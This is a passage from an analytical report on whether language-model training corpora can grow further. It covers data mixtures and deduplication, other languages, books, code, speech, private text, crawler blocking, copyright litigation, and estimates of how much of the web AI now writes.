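Rebalancing topics and formats together worked about as well as a good filter, and adding it to a filter gave a further 1 to 2 points. Seven of the nine tasks played no part in choosing the mixture, so the gains don't come only from tuning it to the other two. But Wettig and colleagues warn that the predicted mixtures are sensitive to noise and may not carry over to larger models.

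These results show that proportions matter, but they don't show that more variety is better. The mixture for MMLU relied heavily on science and technology, and the one for HellaSwag favoured tutorials and pages about homes and hobbies. A developer who cared about only one of these tests would choose a narrower corpus. Targeting many tests broadens the mixture again, and a general-purpose model has to handle far more than nine tasks.

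Rebalancing also uses up text. If aᵢ is the number of tokens available in category i and wᵢ is the share a developer wants it to have, the largest corpus without repetition is

U = the smallest value of aᵢ/wᵢ across all categories

If a topic's share is tripled without repeating any of its text, the corpus can therefore be at most a third of its former size. Wettig and colleagues could allow increases of up to 6.5 times because they needed only 29 billion of their 200 billion tokens. A developer who already trains on everything left after cleaning has no such surplus and must either repeat pages on the favoured topic or use less of the other material. Llama 3's developers, for example, used a classifier to reduce the amount of over-represented material.

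### Selecting for quality and variety together

CuraWeb is an attempt to avoid trading variety for quality. Before filtering, a small model gave every document nine quality scores and a subject. Li and colleagues used these labels throughout to check whether any stage was removing too much of a subject. After filtering and deduplication they had 6.4 billion documents, which they grouped into about 49,000 clusters by embedding. Each document then received a diversity score, which is higher if its cluster is loosely packed and far from other clusters. Li and colleagues combined the two kinds of score as

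s = 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × diversity

and sampled documents so that those with high combined scores were much more likely to enter the corpus.

They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens from each of five corpora. CuraWeb had the highest average score over ten benchmarks, at 48.1 per cent, followed by DCLM-Baseline at 46.3, Nemotron-CC at 45.7, Dolma 3 at 45.3 and FineWeb-Edu at 44.3. They continued training to 1 trillion tokens for only the top two, and CuraWeb's lead over DCLM-Baseline grew from 1.82 points to 1.95.

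CuraWeb's lead over DCLM-Baseline is hard to attribute to variety. By Li and colleagues' entropy measure, DCLM-Baseline is slightly more diverse. Nearly 90 per cent of the lead at 200 billion tokens comes from three benchmarks of knowledge and school mathematics, and the selection had raised the share of science and technical documents from about 20 to 34 per cent. DCLM-Baseline did better on two tests of common sense, HellaSwag and Winogrande. Uniform sampling gave worse results than Li and colleagues' sampling method, but that test changed the quality and diversity scores together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

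They also argue that the lasting lead shows the benefit of variety, because a narrow corpus should run out of new material sooner. A run of 1 trillion tokens is too short to test this, since DCLM-Baseline contains 3.8 trillion. FineWeb-Edu is somewhat better evidence for variety. It had the highest quality score of the five corpora but the lowest entropy, and the model trained on it had the lowest average. This is only one comparison, and the corpora differ in many other ways.

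There is stronger evidence that selection need not narrow a corpus very much. The effective number of broad subjects fell from 21.4 after the first rules to 19.6 in the final corpus. Most of that drop came from the last two steps, which favour valuable documents, while deduplication had almost no effect.

### Documents that repeat each other in different words

Ordinary deduplication compares wording, so it misses translations, paraphrases and independent explanations of the same thing. After removing near-copies by wording from CuraWeb, Li and colleagues removed another 19.4 per cent of documents by comparing embeddings. Some of these were later captures of a page that had changed slightly. Others came from templates, such as salary calculators for each American state, and a single group could contain hundreds of thousands of pages.

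This kind of overlap becomes more common as a corpus grows. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, computed embeddings for about 190 million documents from a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu. They drew random samples of between 10,000 and 100 million documents and found each document's nearest neighbour in its sample. Neighbours get closer in a larger sample even if nothing repeats, simply because the space becomes more crowded. For documents spread evenly over d dimensions, the average gap between neighbours in a sample of N documents should shrink as

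gap ∝ N^(−2/d)

If d were 40, ten times as many documents would narrow the gap by 11 per cent. The measured gap followed a power law in the smaller samples but shrank much faster once the samples passed about 10 million documents. In a corpus of synthetic text, the same change happened at about a tenth as many documents.

Part of this acceleration may arise because small samples miss overlap, as they missed exact copies in the FineWeb tests. Suppose a document has one close twin among the 190 million. A sample of 1 million has about a 0.5 per cent chance of including the twin, and a sample of 100 million has a 53 per cent chance. This would not change the practical consequence, because a corpus that grows towards the whole web will also take in more of its documents' twins.

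Nearest-neighbour distances probably exaggerate how much content repeats, though, because close neighbours are not always redundant. Li and colleagues used the same family of embedding model and had GPT-4o judge pairs of documents. Even among pairs with a similarity of at least 0.99 (1 means identical embeddings), GPT-4o judged that 37.5 per cent were not duplicates. Between 0.90 and 0.92, the figure was 85 per cent. Technical documents in particular can resemble each other because they share vocabulary. Template pages that give each state's tax rate also repeat the same wording, although each page contains a different fact.

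A model's ability also affects whether it learns the same thing from two similar documents. Kazdan and colleagues made altered versions of 1,000 documents by translating them into Chinese, French or German, dropping words or changing letters. For each version they computed the gradient, the direction in which training on that text would adjust the model's parameters. In weak models, the gradients for a document and its translation were often no more alike than those for two unrelated English documents, but in stronger models they were consistently more alike. A translation that is new text to a weak model may therefore be close to a repeat for a stronger one.

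Kazdan and colleagues express the consequence as an effective number of documents:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

Here n is the number of training documents, K is the number of distinct meanings they draw on, and ρ is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the gradients of two documents with the same meaning. If K is 1 billion and n grows from 1 billion to 10 billion, then with a ρ of 0.1 the effective number of documents grows 5.5-fold, from 0.91 billion to 5 billion. With a ρ of 0.5, which a more capable model might have, it grows only 2.5-fold, from 0.67 billion to 1.67 billion. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured K for the web.

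The evidence that this overlap harms training is indirect. Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to recognise paraphrases, so they used exact copies as a worst case. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text drawn repeatedly from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. Small pools did little harm to the smallest models but more to larger ones, so a developer who tested a corpus only on small models would underestimate the problem. But larger models were also trained on proportionally more text, so the largest saw each document about ten times as often as the smallest, which could by itself explain much of the pattern.

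### Rare subjects

The formula also assumes that K stays fixed, so that a larger corpus only adds new versions of old meanings. But K would grow if a larger crawl also brought in unexpected subjects, which the commenter on GPT-3's scaling valued in general crawls.

Arithmetic supports the commenter. If a subject, such as the repair of an obscure musical instrument, appears on one web page in 100 million, WebText's 8 million documents had about an 8 per cent chance of including it. A random collection ten times as large would have a 55 per cent chance. TxT360, with 6.4 billion documents before its final quality filter, should contain about 64 pages on the subject, and a collection ten times larger would contain about 640. Growth from the early corpora to TxT360 therefore made the subject very likely to be included at all. Another tenfold increase would mostly add detail about it, but would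 also bring in subjects a hundred times rarer.

Web pages tend to cluster by subject, and most pages on a rare subject may belong to a few enthusiasts' sites. A crawler that never finds those sites misses nearly all of those pages. Adding new sites should therefore improve coverage of rare subjects more than crawling familiar sites more deeply, but Common Crawl returns to many of the same sites each time. A strict quality filter can then remove the very pages that a larger crawl was supposed to add.

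CuraWeb is a curated corpus drawn from a large crawl, so it also complicates the contrast between large crawls and small curated corpora. Li and colleagues report that it has larger shares of biology, finance and reference works than any of the four corpora they compared it with, although it is smaller than three of them. But they could choose those documents only because they started with 41.4 billion distinct ones. A bigger crawl can improve a corpus without making it larger, by giving developers more to choose from.

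## What could be added from outside the English web?

Besides crawling more English pages, developers could look for text elsewhere. More than half of the pages in Common Crawl are in languages other than English, and most of the world's books, papers and conversations never appear on ordinary web pages. These sources could add subjects that English web text hardly covers, but most are smaller than one might expect or unavailable to developers.

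### Other languages

*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) started with the pages that FineWeb's English filter had rejected, about 60 per cent of the documents in 96 snapshots. Cleaning rules written for English don't suit these pages. Chinese words have fewer characters than English ones and German words have more, so a fixed rule about average word length would delete good text. The team set the thresholds for each language from statistics on its own text, such as its Wikipedia. The corpus has 5 billion documents in 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 11 of the 14 languages tested, models trained on it did better than models trained on earlier multilingual corpora, though a corpus tuned to a single language sometimes gave better results.

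The largest open collection is HPLT 3.0 (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), which combines 57 Common Crawl snapshots with older crawls from the Internet Archive. Oepen, Arefev and colleagues also counted several corpora with the same tokenizer, so their sizes can be compared.

| Corpus | English (trillion tokens) | Other languages (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| MADLAD-400 (Google) | 1.7 | 2.7 |
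| HPLT 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.2 |
| FineWeb and FineWeb2 | 17 | 4.9 |
| HPLT 3.0 | 16 | 13 |

The third row makes English look far more dominant than it is, because FineWeb2 was deduplicated across snapshots but FineWeb was not. Without duplicates, the English text comes to a little over 4 trillion tokens, so Common Crawl has about as much usable text in all other languages combined as in English. HPLT 3.0 has more non-English text, partly because it includes additional crawls and partly because its Chinese and Russian text still contains duplicates across crawls. FineWeb2 and HPLT 3.0 overlap heavily, so their totals can't be added together. Adding other languages would roughly double a corpus of deduplicated English web text, or quadruple it if we accept HPLT 3.0's full count.

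A few large languages supply much of the non-English text. HPLT 3.0 has 658 billion tokens of Spanish and 584 billion of French, but only 3.2 billion of Basque. Text in the smallest languages also lacks variety. In 70 per cent of FineWeb2's language and script combinations, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Adding hundreds of languages to a corpus can therefore add very few new subjects.

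Oepen and colleagues checked quality by having native or fluent speakers read samples in 23 languages, with an average of 348 documents per language. The readers found little pornography and few pages in the wrong language, except in cases such as Bosnian, where most of the text was Serbian. Leftover menus, cut-off passages and similar defects were more common. The 95 per cent intervals for the share of affected documents were 0 to 3 per cent for German, 29 to 43 per cent for English and 47 to 61 per cent for Japanese, so text in other languages is not always worse than English text. These judgements are subjective, however, and one Czech reader marked 34 per cent of documents as unnatural while another marked 1 per cent.

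Oepen and colleagues also trained models of 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each of the four corpora, one language at a time. Across seven languages, the best results came from MADLAD-400, the oldest and smallest corpus. HPLT 3.0 came second, and HPLT 2.0 and FineWeb2 were about level. The runs were too short for a larger corpus to benefit from its size. In Spanish, training on the lowest-rated documents produced clearly worse models, while training on the highest-rated ones did not clearly beat training on a random sample. The researchers suspect that the highest-rated text lacked variety.

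### Does text in one language help with another?

A developer who adds Spanish text to an English corpus gets more tokens, but these may do little for the model's English. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured the effect by training models on two languages in equal parts. They first trained a model on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone and recorded its loss. They then counted how many tokens the bilingual model needed to reach the same loss in that language. The transfer score is

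score = 2 − T/M

where M is the 42 billion tokens of the first model and T is the total for the bilingual one. If the second language makes no difference, the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, and the score is 0. A score of 1 would mean that text in the second language is as useful as text in the first. Below 0, the second language gets in the way.

Most language pairs interfered with each other in training. The mean score was −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't. The researchers tested 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results. Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, but it benefited less from other languages than they did from it.

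These scores come from models with 2 billion parameters. Small models have limited capacity, so a second language competes with the first. Longpre and colleagues found that the loss from adding languages shrinks as models grow, which makes the results less discouraging for large developers. The test also gave half of the training budget to the second language, whereas a developer who has already used all the English text is choosing between non-English text and no new text.

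Their scaling law is more useful for that choice. It replaces the number of training tokens with an effective number. Leaving out repetition and the separate weights for particular languages, this is

D_eff = D_target + τ × D_other

where τ is the value of a token in another language compared with one in the target language. Suppose a developer has 4.4 trillion tokens of English and adds HPLT 3.0's 13 trillion tokens in other languages. If τ is 0.1, the effective amount of English rises to 5.7 trillion tokens. Even if every foreign token were worth as much as an English one, it would rise only to 17.4 trillion, about four times the original amount.

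Non-English text is worth more to a model meant to work in many languages, because Hindi text has its full value for learning Hindi. Other languages can also add facts that nobody has written down in English. But the gradient tests by Kazdan and colleagues suggest that as models become more capable, training on a translation becomes more like repeating the original. Oepen and colleagues machine-translated about 28 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu into 36 languages and language variants, which produced around 1 trillion tokens. The translations may be valuable for a language with little text of its own, but all 36 versions contain the same facts.

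### The shortage of Chinese text

The open web has little Chinese text for the vast number of people who write in the language. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, cites a figure from the tracker W3Techs that Chinese makes up 1.3 per cent of web content, compared with nearly half for English, 6 per cent for Spanish and 5 per cent for Japanese. Much Chinese writing is on platforms such as WeChat and Douyin, which don't share their data with outside developers.

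Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, provide a more direct measurement. From a single Common Crawl snapshot, they obtained 73 million Chinese documents after basic cleaning and removal of exact copies. Recent snapshots have between 2 and 3 billion pages, so this is roughly 3 per cent, which suggests that the W3Techs figure is too low as a guide to text. The documents averaged 1,800 tokens, or about 130 billion in total. A small model trained to imitate the ratings of three large ones rated 20.7 per cent of the documents as high quality. Removing weak sentences from these left 24 billion tokens. Coverage was also uneven, with five of twelve broad subjects each supplying less than 2 per cent of the high-quality documents.

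A hundred such snapshots would provide about 2.4 trillion tokens, many of them duplicates. If removing duplicates leaves a fifth of the text, as it did for FineWeb, the archive contains around half a trillion distinct tokens that would pass this filter. With only basic cleaning, the same calculation gives about 2.6 trillion. The closed platforms hold far more. Educating Silicon estimates from posting rates and average post length that the microblogging site Weibo alone has 38 trillion tokens.

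The Chinese government has begun to treat the shortage as an infrastructure problem. Stan reports that the National Data Administration unveiled a plan in June 2026 to build validated training datasets by 2028 for manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance, agriculture, autonomous driving and robotics. These are mainly industrial fields, so the plan may do more for specialised systems than for the general supply of Chinese prose.

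Despite the shortage, Chinese companies have assembled very large training sets, such as the 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages used for Qwen3. The shortage may limit a model's knowledge of Chinese life and writing more than it limits the total amount of training data.

### Books, papers and court records

Most web corpora leave out PDFs, although many reports, manuals and papers exist only in that format. FinePDFs, which Hugging Face released in 2025, has about 3 trillion tokens, all from PDFs. PDFs take more computation to process than web pages, because some are scans and a program has to recognise the letters in the image.

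Books may be the largest reserve of edited prose. Educating Silicon estimates that the 40 million books Google has scanned contain 3.6 trillion words, or 4.8 trillion tokens, assuming 90,000 words per book. The blog also mentions a DeepMind dataset of about 20 million English books with an average of 167,000 tokens each, which would raise Google's total to 6.7 trillion, but its author doubts that average. Shadow libraries, which distribute books without permission, have about 31 million titles and 3.9 trillion tokens, with an unknown overlap. The highest estimate, 21 trillion tokens, covers all the roughly 180 million distinct books ever published, many of which nobody has scanned.

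Much less book text is openly available. Institutional Books, a 2025 release from Harvard Library's collection, has about 242 billion tokens from nearly a million volumes, which is 5 per cent of the estimated tokens in Google's scans. Copyright restricts access to most newer books, so open collections lean towards older ones, with outdated science and spelling. The benefit for general models is also less certain than the reputation of books suggests, because adding hand-picked sources did not improve DCLM-Baseline.

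Scientific papers are a smaller source. About 180 million publications averaging 4,500 words come to 800 billion words, or roughly 1 trillion tokens. Developers already have some of this text, including the 134 billion tokens of papers in K2-V2's training data. Many of the remaining papers are behind paywalls, and the 4 to 5 million published each year increase the total by only about 2.5 per cent annually. Patents add another 0.2 trillion tokens, but their style is very uniform.

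Price is the main obstacle to adding American court records. The federal system, Pacer, had more than 1 billion documents in 2014, averaging 9.1 pages each. Assuming about 200 words per page and some growth since then, Educating Silicon estimates a total of 2.7 trillion tokens. Pacer charges 10 cents per page, so buying everything would cost around $1 billion. A free archive has only about 1 per cent of the documents, or 30 billion tokens. A large AI company could afford the full set, but a great deal of the text would be legal boilerplate.

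### Code and speech

The Stack v2, a dataset of most public program code, has 775 billion tokens, or about half that after stricter removal of near-copies and rare programming languages. Code appears to be a useful substitute for prose. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which adding code made up for losing up to 75 per cent of the text. But AI developers already use most of the public supply. Educating Silicon estimates that another 20 trillion tokens exist as private code, assuming 1 to 3 trillion lines ever written and 10 tokens per line. Most of it belongs to companies, and some is probably lost.

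Speech offers more new material. YouTube had about 14.7 billion public videos in 2024, with an average length of 615 seconds. Educating Silicon assumes that a quarter of them contain useful speech at 140 words per minute:

14.7 billion × 0.25 × 10.25 minutes × 140 words per minute ≈ 5.3 trillion words

or about 7 trillion tokens. The average is misleading, because half of all videos last a minute or less, so most of the words come from a small number of long recordings. Similar calculations give 4.9 trillion tokens for TikTok, 0.75 trillion for podcasts and about 0.7 trillion for radio and television archives. The total is around 13 trillion, close to the size of FineWeb, but with no comparable evidence of its value for training. Developers would also need access to the recordings and would have to transcribe them. Villalobos and colleagues put the stock of images and video at the equivalent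 of about 300 and 1,350 trillion text tokens respectively, but the conversion is very uncertain, and they don't expect either to change their conclusions much.

### Private text

Private messages and posts on closed platforms are the only human-written reserve large enough to increase today's biggest corpora tenfold. Two sets of estimates agree to within about a factor of two, in trillions of tokens:

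| Source | Villalobos and colleagues | Educating Silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100 | 140 |
| Twitter, now X | 17 | 11 |
| All closed platforms | 760 | Not given |
| Instant messages | Over 1,000 | 650 |
| Email | 625 | 1,200 |

The estimate of 760 trillion tokens for all platforms is very rough. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit, then divided each amount by the site's share of web traffic. The four resulting totals ranged from 140 trillion tokens based on Reddit to 3,000 trillion based on Facebook, and 760 trillion is their geometric mean.

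The two email estimates agree less closely than they appear to, because they cover different periods. Villalobos and colleagues start with about 100 trillion emails a year and assume that 10 per cent are unique and contain 50 words each, so their 625 trillion tokens represent a single year's email. Educating Silicon counts five years of stored email, or 240 trillion tokens a year. For instant messages, the blog assumes that companies keep three years of history and that group chats inflate the reported number of messages.

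Almost all of these messages may be unusable. Their writers did not expect a company to train a model on them, and models can reproduce parts of their training text. Villalobos and colleagues call such training a grave violation of privacy and expect legal challenges. Educating Silicon suggests that privacy-preserving methods might one day allow it, but that a mistake would be too damaging for a major company to risk it.

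Quality is another problem. The average WhatsApp message has fewer than six words and makes little sense without the conversation around it, and much email is advertisements and newsletters. Nobody has published a good test of how useful such text is for pretraining.

Private data is also divided among the companies that own it. Google may have 400 trillion tokens in Gmail and Meta 140 trillion in Facebook posts, but neither can use the other's. Companies may also choose not to use their own data. According to a report cited by Educating Silicon, Meta used no user data to train Llama 3, although its chief executive had boasted that the company's collection was larger than Common Crawl.

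### Paying people to write

Developers could instead commission new text. In a footnote, Villalobos and colleagues imagine 10 million people who each write 40 words a minute for 8 hours a day:

10 million × 40 × 60 × 8 = 192 billion words per day

One estimate puts the annual output at 70 trillion words and the wages at hundreds of billions of dollars. This assumes everyone works 365 days a year. With 250 working days, the output falls to 48 trillion words, or 60 trillion tokens, which is four times the size of FineWeb. At a plausible wage of $10 an hour, that would cost roughly $200 billion.

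The original assumption of 40 words a minute is a typing speed. A writer who has to think or look things up might manage 500 words an hour, which would raise the cost per word almost fivefold. On the original assumptions, $1 billion would buy about 300 billion tokens, only 2 per cent of FineWeb, and at the slower pace it would buy about 60 billion. Commissioned writing makes sense for small amounts of text that the web lacks, such as expert solutions to difficult problems, but not for enlarging a general corpus.

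### How much do the reserves add up to?

The low estimates below mostly cover text that developers can already obtain. The high estimates assume that developers overcome nearly every obstacle, but still exclude private text and commissioned writing. All figures are in trillions of tokens. Some papers and court records may also be counted among the PDFs.

| Reserve | Low | High | Main reason for the difference |
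|---|---|---|---|
| Other languages on the web | 4.9 | 13 | Additional crawls and remaining duplicates |
| PDFs | 3 | 3 | Same corpus in both estimates |
| Books | 0.2 | 21 | Copyright and unscanned books |
| Papers and patents | 0.1 | 1.2 | Paywalls and extraction |
| US federal court records | 0.03 | 2.7 | Fees |
| Public code | 0.4 | 0.8 | Near-copies and rare programming languages |
| Transcribed speech | 0 | 13 | Access and transcription |
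| **Total** | **About 9** | **About 55** | |

Whether this is enough depends on the starting point. For HPLT 3.0, the calculation leaves out other languages, since the corpus already includes them.

| Starting corpus | Tokens now | Tenfold target | Growth with low total | Growth with high total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 0.22 | 2.2 | 40-fold | 250-fold |
| TxT360, distinct English web text | 4.4 | 44 | 3-fold | 13-fold |
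| FineWeb | 15 | 150 | 1.6-fold | 4.6-fold |
| HPLT 3.0 | 30 | 300 | 1.1-fold | 2.4-fold |

Even at the low estimate, these reserves hold several times the text that was needed to enlarge the Pile tenfold. Developers starting from TxT360's distinct English text could reach a tenfold increase only by obtaining nearly everything in the table. Without speech and the books that Google has not scanned, the 13-fold increase falls to about sevenfold. Even at the high estimate, adding these reserves would leave the larger corpora well short of ten times their current size.

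## Is the web still open to collection, and is its new text still written by people?

Most of the text in today's corpora dates from a time when few site owners objected to crawlers and people wrote nearly every page. But since 2023, many site owners have tried to stop AI developers from collecting their pages, and language models have generated a growing share of new pages.

### Asking crawlers to stay away

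A site owner can publish a text file called robots.txt that lists which parts of the site each named crawler should avoid. Excluding Common Crawl from a whole site takes two lines, one naming its crawler, CCBot, and one reading "Disallow: /". *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot as crawlers that collect text for training. Google-Extended is a label rather than a crawler, and owners can use it in robots.txt to refuse to let Google train its Gemini models on their pages.

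A site's robots.txt file is only a request, and a crawler that ignores it can still download every page. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues explain in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) that the convention dates from 1995 and has no legal force, although all major search engines respect it. A site owner who wants to block only AI crawlers has to name each one, so the file may not block a new or unannounced crawler.

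Longpre and colleagues audited about 14,000 web domains behind three corpora made from Common Crawl: C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They took the 2,000 domains with the most tokens in each corpus (3,950 after removing duplicates) and a random 10,000 of the 10.1 million domains that all three corpora share. They used the Internet Archive to track each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site's tokens as restricted if the site barred at least one of several AI developers or web archives from all its pages.

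The share of restricted tokens in the three corpora rose from about 1 per cent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 per cent in April 2024. On the largest domains, it rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent in a year. The increase came just after OpenAI and Google introduced GPTBot and Google-Extended, which gave site owners specific names to exclude. Terms of service restricted crawling more widely, covering sites that supplied 45 per cent of C4's tokens. Most crawlers ignore these terms, but a site owner may be able to sue over a breach.

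These totals overstate how much any one collector loses, because they include sites that bar only OpenAI. The table shows the audit's figures for each organisation alongside a newer count from *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), which covers the million most popular websites.

| Organisation or crawler | Share of tokens on C4's largest domains, April 2024 | Share of the top million sites, August and September 2025 |
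|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPTBot) | 25.9% | 10.6% |
| Anthropic (ClaudeBot) | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Common Crawl (CCBot) | 13.3% | 9.5% |
| Google's AI training (Google-Extended) | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Google Search (Googlebot) | 1.0% | 4.0% |

The two columns don't show a trend, since one counts tokens on a few thousand large sites and the other counts sites of any size. But the newer count includes robots.txt data over time. The share of sites that exclude Googlebot, Google Search's crawler, stayed level from 2023 to 2025, while the share that exclude GPTBot kept rising. About 4 per cent of sites exclude even Googlebot, so the owners of a little over half of the sites that exclude CCBot probably object to AI training or archiving in particular.

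So far, the loss in corpus size is modest. If a developer obeyed every request and gave up 7 per cent of the available text, a tenfold increase would become 9.3-fold. Giving up a third, the proportion on the most restricted of the large sites, would reduce it to 6.7-fold.

### Blocking crawlers at the network

Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for websites, can go further than robots.txt by blocking crawlers, because their requests reach Cloudflare before they reach the site. In *Your site, your rules*, a post on the company's blog, Lee and Becker put Cloudflare's share of web domains at more than 20 per cent, so its default settings affect a large part of the web.

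In July 2025, Cloudflare began to block known AI crawlers by default and to ask owners of new sites whether to let them in, according to AlternativeTo's *Cloudflare blocks AI crawlers by default and launches Pay Per Crawl*. Pay Per Crawl, which started as a private trial at the same time, lets selected publishers charge crawlers for access. According to Cloudflare's documentation, site owners can also respond to a blocked crawler with the standard "Payment Required" code and an invitation to get in touch. In June 2026, Cloudflare added prices that can vary by page or request.

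Lee and Becker announced that Cloudflare would make its defaults stricter on 15 September 2026. On new customers' sites, it would block training crawlers from pages with adverts but still admit search crawlers. A crawler that does both would face the stricter rule. The post puts Googlebot, BingBot and Applebot in this group, so an owner who blocks training would also block them, unless the owner opts out. This puts pressure on Google, Microsoft and Apple to use separate crawlers for search and training. Until they do, some owners will have to choose between being found in search and keeping their text out of training.

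Blocking of this kind works best on crawlers that identify themselves. A crawler that imitates a person's browser is harder to stop, and Lee and Becker acknowledge that crawler and human traffic are increasingly hard to tell apart. Common Crawl identifies itself, so developers who rely on its archive may lose access to more of the web than those who use less scrupulous crawlers. Its crawls have shrunk recently. Blocking may have contributed, but so may a smaller budget or a different choice of sites.

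### Do the best sites close first?

Restrictions on crawling grew most among news sites, forums and social media. On the largest domains in the 2024 audit, the restricted share of news text rose from 3 per cent to nearly 45 per cent in a year. Longpre and colleagues expected crawls that respect robots.txt to contain less news and discussion, and more text from shops and organisations' own sites.

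More reliable news sites are more likely to block AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) tested how sites responded to a visitor that identified itself as one of Anthropic's crawlers. About 18 per cent of reputable news sites appeared to block it, compared with 10 per cent of misinformation sites. A crawl that respects these blocks therefore over-represents less trustworthy news.

A general model could probably do without many famous sites, since hand-picked sources did not improve DCLM-Baseline. Losing forums may matter more, because DCLM-Baseline's classifier was trained partly on popular Reddit posts. News sites also supply much of the text about recent events, which archives of older pages cannot replace.

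### What the courts allow

Developers in the United States rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying of copyrighted works without permission. Courts weigh four factors, including the effect on the market for the original work.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in a group of authors' lawsuit against Anthropic that training a model on books was fair use, and so was scanning printed books that the company had bought. He did not extend that ruling to the millions of pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded to build a permanent library. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over those copies, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

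At 90,000 words, a book has about 112,500 tokens, so the settlement cost Anthropic

$3,000 ÷ 112,500 tokens ≈ $0.027 per token

At that rate, a trillion tokens would cost $27 billion. Under the same ruling, a developer could buy and scan the books instead. A trillion tokens would take about 9 million books, which would cost $180 million at $20 per copy, including scanning. The ruling makes books a more realistic source for large companies, at least for titles they can buy. However, other courts don't have to follow it, and because the case settled, no higher court will review it.

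An Indian court has made a similar distinction. The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win* reports that the judge provisionally accepted training as a form of private use for research and refused to order OpenAI to stop using articles from the news agency ANI. But the copies used for training must come from lawful sources, which rules out shadow libraries and paywalled sites accessed without permission. The main proceedings are still to come.

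The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, and several other news publishers have joined the case. In September 2026, Microsoft, a co-defendant, asked the court to rule that training on books and news is fair use (Law360, *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*). The US Justice Department also sided with OpenAI, arguing that the public benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm" (Boston 25 News, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*).

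The publishers' best evidence is about that competitive harm. Digiday's *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* quotes internal messages in which the head of ChatGPT called OpenAI's products "largely substitutive" and an "existential threat" to publishers. According to Microsoft's records, people clicked through to the New York Times and Daily News 83 to 93 per cent less often from its chatbot than from its search engine. This evidence is more relevant to chatbots that answer questions about the news than to training, so the court could treat the two differently.

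Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that the publishers asked the judge in late October not to find that training on news is fair use. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that 10.8 million works are at stake and that both sides are waiting for a summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

If the works in the case average 837 words, like the New York Times articles in van den Bosch and colleagues' test, they contain about 11 billion tokens, or 0.25 per cent of the English web text in TxT360. The precedent matters far more than the works themselves, because the same argument could apply to almost any page that someone wrote for money. A victory for OpenAI wouldn't open closed sites, because fair use can excuse copying but doesn't oblige owners to send their pages to crawlers.

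Many developers already pay for some text. David Buttle, who founded a coalition of publishers that license content to AI companies, told Digiday that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Perplexity and Mistral had signed deals with publishers. In 2024, press reports put Google's agreement with Reddit at about $60 million a year and OpenAI's with News Corp at up to $250 million over five years. Large developers can afford many deals of this size, but academic groups and makers of open corpora usually cannot, so paid access is likely to widen the gap between private and public training sets.

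### How much of the web do language models write?

Researchers estimate how much of the web is AI-written by running a sample of pages through a detector, a program that looks for patterns typical of language-model text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots.

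Two other projects looked only at new pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, covers 55,400 English articles with publication dates from Common Crawl.

| Study | Pages counted | Share with AI-written text |
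|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, online in August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, online in July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, but only dated pages published since ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly published by mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | English articles published since early 2025, mainly AI-written | About 50% |

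The shares are higher for new pages than for a whole crawl because a crawl also includes many pages that people wrote before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Articles probably have the highest share because companies publish them cheaply in bulk to attract visitors from search engines. The 35 per cent from the Pew study is also hard to generalise, because only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a machine-readable date, as Pew Research Center explains in its methodology, and these pages are not a random selection.

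#### Why do two studies of the same archive disagree?

The gap between 24 and 10 per cent is harder to explain, especially since Visokay and colleagues put pages only in English at 32.8 per cent. Both teams used the same detector, Open Pangram, but only Visokay and colleagues corrected for its mistakes. If p is the true share of AI-written pages, s is the fraction of these that the detector catches, and e is the fraction of human-written pages that it wrongly flags, the share it flags is

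f = p·s + (1 − p)·e

and so

p = (f − e)/(s − e)

Open Pangram flagged about 1 per cent of pages in the Pew study's crawls from before ChatGPT, so e is about 0.01. In a test with fully AI-written English text, Visokay and colleagues found that the detector caught 72 per cent. With these values, the Pew study's 10 per cent becomes

(0.10 − 0.01)/(0.72 − 0.01) ≈ 0.13

or 13 per cent, which closes only a small part of the gap.

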